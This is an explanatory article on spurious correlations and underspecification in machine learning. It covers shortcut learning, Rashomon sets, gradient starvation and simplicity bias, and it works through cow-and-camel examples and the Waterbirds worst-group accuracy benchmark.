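# Spurious correlations, underspecified training pipelines and what they mean for deployed models

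## When is a spurious correlation a case of underspecification?

In supervised learning, a program fits a function to labelled examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cow". Training adjusts the function until its outputs agree with the labels, and the resulting function is called the predictor. To estimate how well it will do on new inputs, practitioners split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. The held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data (statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or iid), so a high score is evidence only that the predictor will do well on average on more data of the same sort.

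Deployed models seldom receive data exactly like their training data. Any such difference is a distribution shift, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife camera moves to another region. How much damage a shift does depends on the features the model uses. A core feature is one that the task is meant to depend on, such as the animal in a picture of an animal. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but not in some setting where the model must work. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. For example, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that most photographs of cows show them on grass, and that neural networks trained on such photographs can fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

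D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) offered a further explanation for such failures, many of which were already known, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They argue that many training pipelines are underspecified, meaning that the same pipeline could return many different predictors with equally strong test scores, and these can behave very differently once deployed. They distinguish this from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used. A spurious correlation can be involved in either kind of failure, and the remedy for one may not fix the other.

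### Predictive risk and the near-optimal set

A training pipeline, in the paper's terms, is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. It includes the data, the network's architecture, the optimiser with its settings, and the held-out test. The 2020 preprint of the paper gives the formal definitions. A pipeline picks a predictor f from a class of functions F, for example all the functions that a given architecture can compute. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The predictive risk of f is its expected loss on the training distribution P:

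R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the input X and the label Y are a random draw from P. If every mistake costs 1 and every right answer costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate, and a predictor with 95% accuracy has a risk of 0.05. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The held-out test then estimates R(f) from examples that played no part in training.

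The near-optimal set, F*, contains the predictors that the pipeline could return with practically the same, near-lowest risk. A pipeline is underspecified when F* has many distinct members. This alone does no harm, since two networks with quite different weights can give the same answer to every input they will ever receive. It becomes a problem when members of F* give different answers to inputs outside the training distribution. The pipeline then has no basis for selecting the predictor its builders want, even if F* contains it.

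The preprint introduces the idea with a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations, and therefore infinitely many solutions. Shortcuts can arise in the same way. Suppose a predictor computes the weighted sum w₁ × core + w₂ × background, and in every training example both features are +1 when the label is +1 and −1 when it is −1. The output then equals the label whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is one equation in two unknowns. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all solve it, and they give identical outputs on any held-out example from the same distribution. But on an input with core feature +1 and background −1, their outputs are +1, −1 and 0 respectively. More training examples of the same kind would not narrow the choice of weights, because each one gives the same equation.

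Trained networks rarely perform exactly equally, so calling them "practically the same" requires a numerical threshold. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which proposes a method for learning from underspecified data, defines a near-optimal set with an explicit threshold ε and states that training and validation data from the training distribution cannot distinguish between models in the set. This is strictly true only if the models have equal risk. If some are slightly better, a large enough held-out test can rank them, and whether they count as practically the same depends on whether anyone treats the small difference as meaningful.

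### Structural conflict and missing combinations

Much of the earlier research on spurious correlations dealt with structural conflict rather than underspecification. In a structural conflict, the best predictor on the training distribution must use the spurious feature, so a predictor that ignores it gets a lower held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of surgical ink in skin images, where a doctor's marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks.

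The two diagnoses imply different results from retraining. Under structural conflict, predictors with low risk rely on the spurious feature, so identically trained models should share the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, several predictors have equally low risk, and training runs that differ only in the random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data) may produce different ones.

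Retraining is better at showing that a pipeline is underspecified than at ruling it out. If the retrained predictors match on the held-out test and clearly differ elsewhere, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all share a defect, the cause could be structural conflict or a consistent bias in the optimiser or the architecture. With such a bias, a network might learn backgrounds so much more easily than animals that it relies on the background with every seed, even though the animal would have predicted the label just as well.

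Whether a pipeline that reliably returns the shortcut counts as underspecified depends on the definition. It does not meet the journal abstract's definition, which requires that the pipeline can return many distinct predictors, because it in effect returns only one. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language summary by D'Amour and Heller (2021), describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces, and this pipeline has that gap. The narrower definition has the advantage that retraining can test it directly. For choosing a remedy, though, it is more useful to know whether the training distribution itself favours the shortcut, which cannot be determined by counting predictors.

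The preprint also connects the distinction to causal inference, noting that the underspecified failure corresponds to a lack of positivity. Epidemiologists assume positivity when they estimate the effect of a treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define it as the assumption that every combination of confounding variables that occurs in a population has a non-zero probability of the action under study. If no doctor ever gives a certain drug to patients over eighty, medical records cannot show what the drug does to them without extrapolation from younger patients. In image classification, the counterpart is a combination of core and spurious features that is missing from the data, such as a cow on sand. The training data then do not constrain the predictor's output for that combination, so the output depends on the rest of the pipeline.

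Zivich and colleagues distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity, which is useful here too. Some combinations never occur in the population the data come from, while others do occur but happen to be missing from a finite sample. If 5% of cows stand on sand, a sample of 20 cow photographs has about a 36% chance of including none of them, but a sample of 200 will almost certainly include some. Collecting more data from the same source therefore helps with combinations that are missing by chance, but not with those that never occur in the population.

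How often each problem arises is an empirical question. D'Amour and colleagues think structural conflict cannot fully explain spurious correlations, because in many perception tasks the relevant features are enough to recover the label with high certainty. A picture of a cow, for example, usually shows enough of the animal to identify it. If so, a network can reach a near-perfect score without the grass, and conflict does not explain why it uses the grass.

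### One example in three versions

A small example shows how the diagnosis changes with the numbers. A classifier has to separate cows from camels, which are equally common. It can use one core feature, the animal's appearance, and one spurious feature, the background. Appearance matches the label when it points to the right animal, and background matches when a cow stands on grass or a camel on sand. The two features are independent given the label. The animal rule uses only appearance, and the background rule uses only the background. In the table, "random backgrounds" means a deployment setting where each animal stands on grass half of the time.

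| Version | Appearance matches label | Background matches label | Held-out accuracy, animal rule | Held-out accuracy, background rule | Random backgrounds, animal rule | Random backgrounds, background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| (b) | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| (c) | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 50% |

Version (a), in which appearance and background always match, is underspecification in the strict sense. The data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, so they don't determine the answer for a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Four rules therefore score 100% on the held-out test. One follows the animal, one follows the background, one answers "cow" whenever the features disagree, and one answers "camel" whenever they disagree. With random backgrounds, they score 100%, 50%, 75% and 75% respectively, but no held-out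 test from the same distribution as the training data can separate them, however large it is. *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, a paper that trains several models to rely on different features, states more generally that validation within the training domain cannot select a model for use outside it without additional assumptions.

In version (b), the background suggests the wrong animal in 5% of photographs. Every combination of animal and background now occurs, and the animal rule is the single best rule. On 1,000 held-out photographs, it makes no errors and the background rule makes about 50. Both rules belong to F* only if a difference of five percentage points is treated as negligible, and few people would treat it that way.

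Intermediate rules make the tolerance matter more than this suggests. Suppose a predictor follows the background in a tenth of the photographs where animal and background disagree, and follows the animal in all the others. Disagreements make up 5% of the held-out data, so the predictor loses half a point and scores 99.5%. With random backgrounds, disagreements make up half of the data, and it loses five points. Any error of this kind is ten times larger with random backgrounds than on the held-out data. If the background had matched the label 99% of the time in training, the factor would be fifty. So a difference that looks like noise on the held-out test can be serious in use. A pipeline in version (b) is underspecified within a tolerance, and the more closely the background matches the label, the smaller that tolerance must be to exclude such predictors.

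In version (c), appearance matches the label only 90% of the time, perhaps because some photographs are blurred, while the background still matches 95% of the time. The two features disagree in 14% of photographs, and the background is right in about 68% of those. The predictor with the best average accuracy therefore always follows the background. It scores 95% overall but 0% on photographs where the background does not match the label. The animal rule scores 90% in every group, meaning every combination of label and background, so its average accuracy is five points lower. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a predictor does worst, is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the animal rule.

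This is structural conflict. The training data include every combination of animal and background, and more data from the same source would only make the advantage of the background clearer. A tolerance of five points would admit the animal rule to F* here as well, but version (c) would still differ from version (b). Reducing the average error favours the animal rule in (b) but the background rule in (c), so better optimisation makes the problem worse in (c).

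*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a more general result about this kind of conflict. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same had the spurious feature been different. Under the paper's causal assumptions, any predictor that beats the invariant one when the label and the spurious feature are positively correlated does worse than the invariant one when they are negatively correlated. In version (c), the background rule beats the animal rule as long as the background matches the label more than 90% of the time. If the match rate fell to 5%, the background rule's accuracy would also fall to 5%, while the animal rule would still score 90%.

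The border between versions (b) and (c) also depends on the network. A weak network that can identify the animal in only 90% of photographs faces a structural conflict, even if a person could identify it in all of them. A stronger network trained on the same photographs might not face one. This makes results harder to interpret on benchmarks such as Waterbirds, in which birds appear on matching and mismatching backgrounds.

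### Shortcut learning and Rashomon sets

Two older lines of work describe much the same phenomenon. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some rules solve the training data, some of those also solve an iid test, and only some of those are the intended solution, which keeps working when the data change in systematic ways. They define a shortcut as a rule that solves the iid test but fails on the changed data.

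Their toy experiment is close to version (a). They trained a small fully connected network to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work on an iid test set, so an iid test cannot show which one the network learned. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance on images where location no longer predicted the class. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. The choice of architecture can therefore exclude some of the rules that fit the training data.

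They also tell a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. The maze had the same gap as version (a), because until then no wall had combined one colour with the smell of another.

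Shortcut learning and underspecification overlap, but a shortcut is a single rule, whereas underspecification is a property of the pipeline. The background rule is a shortcut in all three versions of the cow example, including (c), where the training distribution favours it. A pipeline can be underspecified even if it happens to return the intended predictor. D'Amour and colleagues accept the analysis of Geirhos and colleagues, and also claim that pipelines identical except for their random seed can produce predictors with different shortcuts.

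The other line of work is older and comes from statistics. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where many different models have about the same minimum error, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. His simplest example was linear regression with five variables chosen from 30. There are about 140,000 such equations, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error while differing substantially in which variables appear to matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

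Breiman was concerned with interpretation. If many models fit equally well, an analyst should hesitate to draw conclusions about nature from any one of them. D'Amour and colleagues are concerned with behaviour. If the models rely on different features, their predictions may stop agreeing when the data change. *Underspecification* extends Breiman's observation from scientific inference to engineering, where it matters even to people who don't care what the model reveals about the world.

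Later authors defined Breiman's idea exactly, but their definitions differ. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, fix a reference model and define the population Rashomon set as all models in a class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference. This is close to F*. They measure how much a model depends on a feature by its model reliance, which is the expected loss after scrambling the feature divided by the expected loss before. In version (c) of the cow example, scrambling the background raises the error of the background rule from 5% to 50%, a reliance of 10, and leaves the error of the animal rule unchanged, a reliance of 1. With the background rule as the reference and ε at five percentage points, both rules are in the set. Fisher and colleagues call the range of reliance across the whole set model class reliance, and it shows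 how much models that perform well can differ in their use of a feature.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, instead use training loss to define the empirical Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a margin θ of the best model's. They measure its size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of the space of candidate models that the set takes up. They consider a large set desirable because it may contain a simpler or fairer model that is just as accurate. This is compatible with the worry about underspecification, because although a large set may well include a predictor that ignores the background, ordinary training does not specifically select for it.

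A set defined by training loss can also include models that have memorised the training examples and would fail the held-out test, so it is not F*. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of explanations for scene-understanding models, notes that authors tailor the definition to their purpose. It uses a version based on a validation set, which is closer to F*. Even this version differs from F*, because a Rashomon set is defined for a data set and a class of models, while F* includes only models the pipeline could return. An optimiser may never reach large parts of the class.

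Equally accurate models may also give the same individual different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of optimisers in financial forecasting, points out that two predictors can both belong to the Rashomon set and still diverge sharply on individual cases. However, looking for conflicting predictions does not reveal every shortcut. In version (a), the animal rule and the background rule agree on every held-out photograph, so no predictions would conflict. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for such cases, where models reach the same decision from different features. The paper looks for it by comparing feature attributions, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output, but warns that different attributions are not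 conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

Nobody can list and inspect all the members of F* for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues could compute the range of reliance for some simpler classes of model, but described the same computation for neural networks as an open problem. D'Amour and colleagues instead sampled the set by training the same pipeline repeatedly with small changes, such as a new random seed. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, a later comment on Breiman's paper, D'Amour (2021) wrote that he noticed only after the project was complete that Breiman had already included a small version of the experiment.

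## Why do networks learn the spurious feature when the core feature would do?

If a photograph shows enough of a cow to identify it, the labels alone don't explain why a network would use the grass. The explanation must lie in how training works. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the average loss, then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, estimates that direction from a random batch of examples at each step. When many sets of weights fit the data equally well, the one that training reaches depends on the path it takes. When one set is only slightly better than the others, training may stop long before reaching it.

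### A two-feature example

In version (b) of the cow example, the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature equals y. The spurious feature, the background, equals 2y in 95% of examples (the majority) and −2y in the other 5% (the minority), so it is a stronger but less reliable signal than the core feature. The predictor computes w₁ × core + w₂ × spurious and predicts the label from the sign of this output. The margin m of an example is the output multiplied by the label, which is positive when the prediction is correct. It equals w₁ + 2w₂ for majority examples and w₁ − 2w₂ for minority examples. The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

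At zero weights, every example has the same loss, ln 2 or about 0.69, and affects the gradient equally. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of label times feature. For the core feature this average is 1, and for the spurious feature it is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8. With weights in the ratio 1 to 1.8, the minority margin is proportional to 1 − 2 × 1.8 = −2.6, so after one step the predictor follows the background rule, getting every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

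Later steps undo this slowly, because an example's influence on the weights is 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as its margin m grows. The table gives approximate values for a learning rate (step size) of 0.1.

| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −1.1 |
| 220 | 1.9 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 36,000 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| 57 million | 14.7 | 0.74 | 13.2 |

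During the first 40 steps, the loss on minority examples doubles to about 1.4. By then each majority example has a pull of only 0.07, compared with 0.75 for each minority example, so the minority begins to influence training despite its small numbers. The spurious weight peaks just above 1 after about 100 steps. After about 220 steps, the predictor starts to classify the minority correctly, and its held-out accuracy rises from 95% to 100%.

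Training continues to move towards the largest-margin solution, the direction of the weights that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Here that solution uses the core feature alone, because a spurious weight of either sign lowers the margin of one of the two groups. However, the spurious weight never returns to zero. Once all margins are large, an example with margin m has a pull close to e^(−m), and the two groups' pulls on the spurious weight cancel when 0.95e^(−2w₂) = 0.05e^(2w₂), so w₂ = ln(19)/4, or about 0.74. Training approaches the largest-margin solution only because the core weight keeps growing, which makes the spurious weight negligible by comparison. This growth is slow because every pull shrinks as the margins grow, so the core weight increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The spurious weight is a tenth of the core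 weight after 36,000 steps and a twentieth after 57 million.

Whether the leftover weight does harm depends on the inputs the model sees in deployment. After step 220, the predictor is right on all four combinations of animal and background in the data. Even after 36,000 steps, it would still fail on an input whose misleading background signal was more than ten times as strong as its core signal, as might happen if most of the cow were hidden.

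The result depends on how strong the spurious feature is and how often it matches the label. If the spurious feature were +1 or −1 instead of +2 or −2, the first step would move the weights in the ratio 1 to 0.9, and the predictor would classify the minority correctly from the start. So a 95% correlation is not enough to produce the background rule if the two features are equally strong. If instead the background always matched the label, as in version (a), every gradient would point along (1, 2). Starting from zero weights, training would always keep that ratio, and the predictor would follow the background whenever the two features disagreed, because the training data would contain no such examples to correct it.

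*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar condition for neural networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, which approximates a very wide network as nearly linear in its weights. If α is the majority's share of the data, the spurious feature dominates early training when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. The expected loss then rises above ln 2 on minority examples and falls below it on majority examples. If strength means squared size, the worked example gives 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for the spurious feature against 1 for the core feature. The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for the bird and the background separately. The background outputs settled much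 faster.

The spurious feature also slows learning of the core feature. In the worked example, the core weight is 0.75 after 40 steps and 1.9 after 220, but without the spurious feature it would be 1.3 and 3.0. Majority examples contain the core feature too, but once the background has given them a large margin, they contribute little to the gradient. Researchers call this gradient starvation. It only delays learning in this linear example, but in a network that has to build its features during training, the delay can last longer than the training run.

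### Simplicity bias

The features in the example differed in strength, but both were single numbers that the predictor could use directly. Real features also differ in how hard they are to compute. Standard training tends to find simple functions. This tendency, called simplicity bias, had mostly been seen as a benefit because it might explain why networks generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A "linear" feature, with positive examples above zero and negative examples below, needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

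One of their synthetic data sets has 50 features, of which one is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab. Each predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled a feature's values across examples, as Fisher and colleagues do to measure model reliance. Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' AUC, a score of how well they separate the classes, to 0.5, which is chance level. Randomising all 49 slab features at once left the AUC at a perfect 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, so a lack of capacity or data does not explain why the other networks ignored them.

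The image version joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their scores. GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

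Shah and colleagues also prove a result for a small network with one hidden layer, where either of two input coordinates is enough to determine the label. One, the linear coordinate, equals the label. The other, a 3-slab feature, is 0 for negative examples and randomly −1 or +1 for positive ones. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly changed. The worked example suggests that this happens because the first step follows the average of label times feature. That average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab coordinate, where the positive examples at −1 and +1 cancel.

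Simplicity bias can also lower held-out accuracy. In another experiment, the linear feature was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the 7-slab features still allowed 100%. Fully connected networks again used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. This resembles version (b), except that the predictor training fails to find is five points more accurate on the held-out test. Simplicity bias can therefore keep a pipeline from returning any of the lowest-risk predictors in F*, as well as influence which of them it returns. A held-out score of 95% doesn't reveal this failure unless someone knows that 100% was possible.

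The argument is weakest when it extends from these data sets to photographs. Shah and colleagues could count linear pieces because they had built the features themselves, and nobody has a comparable count for "grass" or "cow". They hypothesize that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones, but their experiments do not test this. One reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, mentioned other reviewers' concerns about overly broad claims.

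### A proof for the XOR problem

The theorem of Shah and colleagues concerns a core feature that sits in a single coordinate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) covers a core feature that the network has to compute from two coordinates. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone is informative about the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network on logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step.

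The proof follows the features through two phases. At the start, a hidden unit's contribution may have the wrong sign for the spurious feature, but a very short period of training corrects this. The spurious feature then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a similar proportional rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer follows the third number on almost every input. In the second phase, which takes up most of the training, the majority examples have large margins and so contribute little to the gradient. Growth of the spurious feature slows and growth of the XOR feature almost stops, which is gradient starvation in a nonlinear network.

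Training runs for about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. At that point, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority group and close to 0% on the minority group, with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

The theorem assumes small initial weights, large batches and a learning rate within certain limits. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ, the minority's share of the data, is much smaller than 1/log d, so it shrinks to zero as the input dimension d grows. The shortcut's held-out accuracy, 1 − λ, then approaches 100%. In effect, the theorem covers the case between versions (a) and (b), where the shortcut belongs to F* under any fixed tolerance.

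LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a constant λ. In the simulations, which used 100-dimensional inputs and ten hidden units, the spurious feature grew and then shrank. When λ was large enough, several units picked up the XOR feature around step 500. The network split into units that responded to XOR and units that responded to the shortcut, and the shortcut units did not disappear. This fits evidence from last-layer retraining that networks often encode core features but make little use of them.

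In the calculation for a single representative unit, the spurious feature levels off when its margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and about 0.014 when 0.1% are. If the XOR feature starts at 0.01, it takes more than twenty times as long to overtake the spurious feature in the second case, and a training run of ordinary length could easily end before it does.

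The full proof covers only two-layer networks with ±1 inputs, one core feature and one spurious feature, but it agrees with the earlier results that the feature with the larger early gradient grows first and then removes the pressure to learn anything else. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this with an experiment that trained a network, found the dominant directions in its weights, and trained again with those directions removed from the gradient updates. The network then learned complex features that ordinary training had left out, so the information had been in the data all along.

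### Skews in the data and memorised exceptions

Simplicity bias explains why networks rely on the spurious feature when the core feature is harder to compute. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether networks would still rely on the spurious feature if the core feature were easy to compute. They considered only tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly, has the same distribution in training and in use, and is independent of the spurious feature given the label. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the predictor receives the two features separately. The worked example is the smallest task of this kind.

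They identify two causes of failure. One, statistical skew, is the slow correction in the worked example. They prove that the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To test this on networks, they built a balanced data set in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in half the images and disagreed in the other half. They then copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the largest-margin solution stays the same, but networks trained with the copies relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

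Their other cause, the geometric skew, affects the largest-margin solution itself, so longer training does not remove it. Every cow in the worked example has the same core value, but real cows vary, and a larger collection contains more that are hard to recognise. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, on digits and photographs, linear classifiers needed larger weights to give every training example a margin of at least 1 as the number of examples grew. The few minority examples therefore need smaller core weights than the whole data set does. The largest-margin solution is the one that achieves a margin of 1 with the smallest weights. It keeps them small by using the spurious feature to classify most of the majority and the core feature mainly for the exceptions.

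Their theorem expresses this through r, the length of the core weights needed for the minority alone divided by the length needed for all examples. When the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight in the largest-margin solution lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. If r is above 0.25, the lower bound is negative and no longer guarantees a positive weight. If r is 1, the upper bound is 0, so the classifier puts no positive weight on the spurious feature.

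The theorems concern linear classifiers. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that the weights grow with the number of examples but do not explain why, though they suspect that rarer, harder examples are responsible. They rely on experiments for networks. In one, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. A ResNet lost at least 20 points of accuracy when all the test images were green, although tint and label were uncorrelated. They traced the loss to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. An audit limited to correlations between visible attributes and labels would have missed it.

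A third explanation is the size of the network. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that a network with far more parameters than training examples can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the exceptions. It memorises an example by fitting details peculiar to it, such as the noise in one photograph, which doesn't help it classify new examples of the same kind. The network can therefore reach 100% training accuracy in every group and still fail on new photographs of cows on sand.

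In version (c), the animal's appearance matches the label in 90% of photographs and the background matches it in 95%. Among 1,000 training photographs, a predictor that follows the animal has about 100 exceptions to memorise, and one that follows the background has about 50. If each exception takes a similar amount of extra weight, the solution with the smallest weights follows the background. Even a network too small to memorise anything would favour the background here. Memorisation also weakens the pressure to learn the core feature, because the exceptions contribute little loss once a large network has fitted them.

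The argument assumes that the core feature only partly predicts the label, which is how Nagarajan and colleagues characterise the setting of Sagawa and colleagues. In version (b) the animal rule has no exceptions, so counting exceptions favours the animal. The geometric skew extends similar reasoning to that case, since a cow that is hard to recognise requires extra weight even when the animal rule gets it right. The results of Shah and colleagues also show signs of memorisation. With the noisy linear feature, their networks correctly classified between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples but only about 95% of the test examples, and they did not use the slab features. The extra training accuracy must have come from something that did not carry over to new data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, likewise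 warn that a network can easily overfit a handful of minority examples and keep the shortcut.

The accounts differ most clearly on whether longer training helps. Under a statistical skew it does, but very slowly. In the XOR model it helps if exceptions are common enough, because fresh examples keep arriving and the network cannot memorise them. It does not help with a geometric skew. Once a large network has memorised a fixed set of exceptions, it can learn little more from them. The accounts also differ on whether the core feature has to be complex (simplicity bias), only partly predictive (memorisation) or neither (the two skews). Several of these conditions can hold in the same data set, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the failures even in the simplest tasks.

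### Would another seed choose another feature?

In the cases they cover, these theories give little support to D'Amour and colleagues' claim that the seed can determine which shortcut a predictor learns. In the worked example, the logistic loss is convex, and training moves toward the same solution from any starting weights. In version (a), the starting weights have a permanent effect, because the gradients never change the component of the weights perpendicular to (1, 2). But the other component grows, so with small initial weights the predictor ends up following the background whatever the seed. The largest-margin solution in Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem also depends on the data, not the seed.

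The results for nonlinear networks do involve random initial weights, but they also predict that different training runs will agree. The XOR theorem holds with high probability over both the initial weights and the random batches, so nearly every seed leads to the same shortcut. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks into ensembles, and the ensembles still relied exclusively on the simplest feature. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem describes an average over initial weights, so it doesn't show how much individual runs differ.

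So far the optimiser's bias has been consistent, but the outcome could depend on the initial weights when two features are about equally easy to learn. Suppose both grow in proportion to their current size, as features do early in the XOR model, and one grows 10% faster. By the time it has grown a thousandfold, the other has grown about five-hundredfold, so the slower feature would stay ahead if its initial weight were a little more than twice as large. Gradient starvation could then preserve its lead. If the faster feature grew at twice the rate, the slower one would need a head start of more than thirty to one. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains from ordinary ensembles to the combination of several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, which is compatible with this account. On that reading, the random seed would seldom affect whether a network learns the grass or the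 cow, but it might well affect whether it learns the grass's colour or its texture.

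## How is reliance on spurious features measured, and what do the benchmarks show?

The usual measure of reliance on a spurious feature is worst-group accuracy, which the cow example has already used. Researchers sort the test examples by label and spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. For a predictor f, the measure is:

WGA(f) = min over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

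where n_g is the number of test examples in group g, the sum runs over those examples, and 1[...] equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason for measuring worst-group accuracy. After deployment, the groups may appear in any proportions. The model's average accuracy is the mean of its group accuracies weighted by those proportions, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, provided that the examples within each group stay the same.

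### Waterbirds and three other benchmarks

The same paper introduced Waterbirds, which became the standard image benchmark for spurious correlations. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a new background. The waterbird class contains seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards. All other species are classed as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

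There are 4,795 training images. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, gives the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, and the other two follow from the 95% rule. The accuracies in the last column are invented to show how average accuracy can be high even when a model fails on one group.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy (invented) |
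|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |

This predictor would average 96.9% accuracy on test images in the same proportions, and its worst-group accuracy would be 60%. Getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower the average by only 0.7 points.

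The actual test set has different proportions. Sagawa and colleagues put half of the test birds of each kind on land and half on water so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. They computed the average by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the predictor in the table would average about 87% rather than 96.9%, assuming waterbirds are as common in the test set as in training. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, has the same balance. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner would usually have only a skewed validation set, on which tuning for the worst group is noisier.

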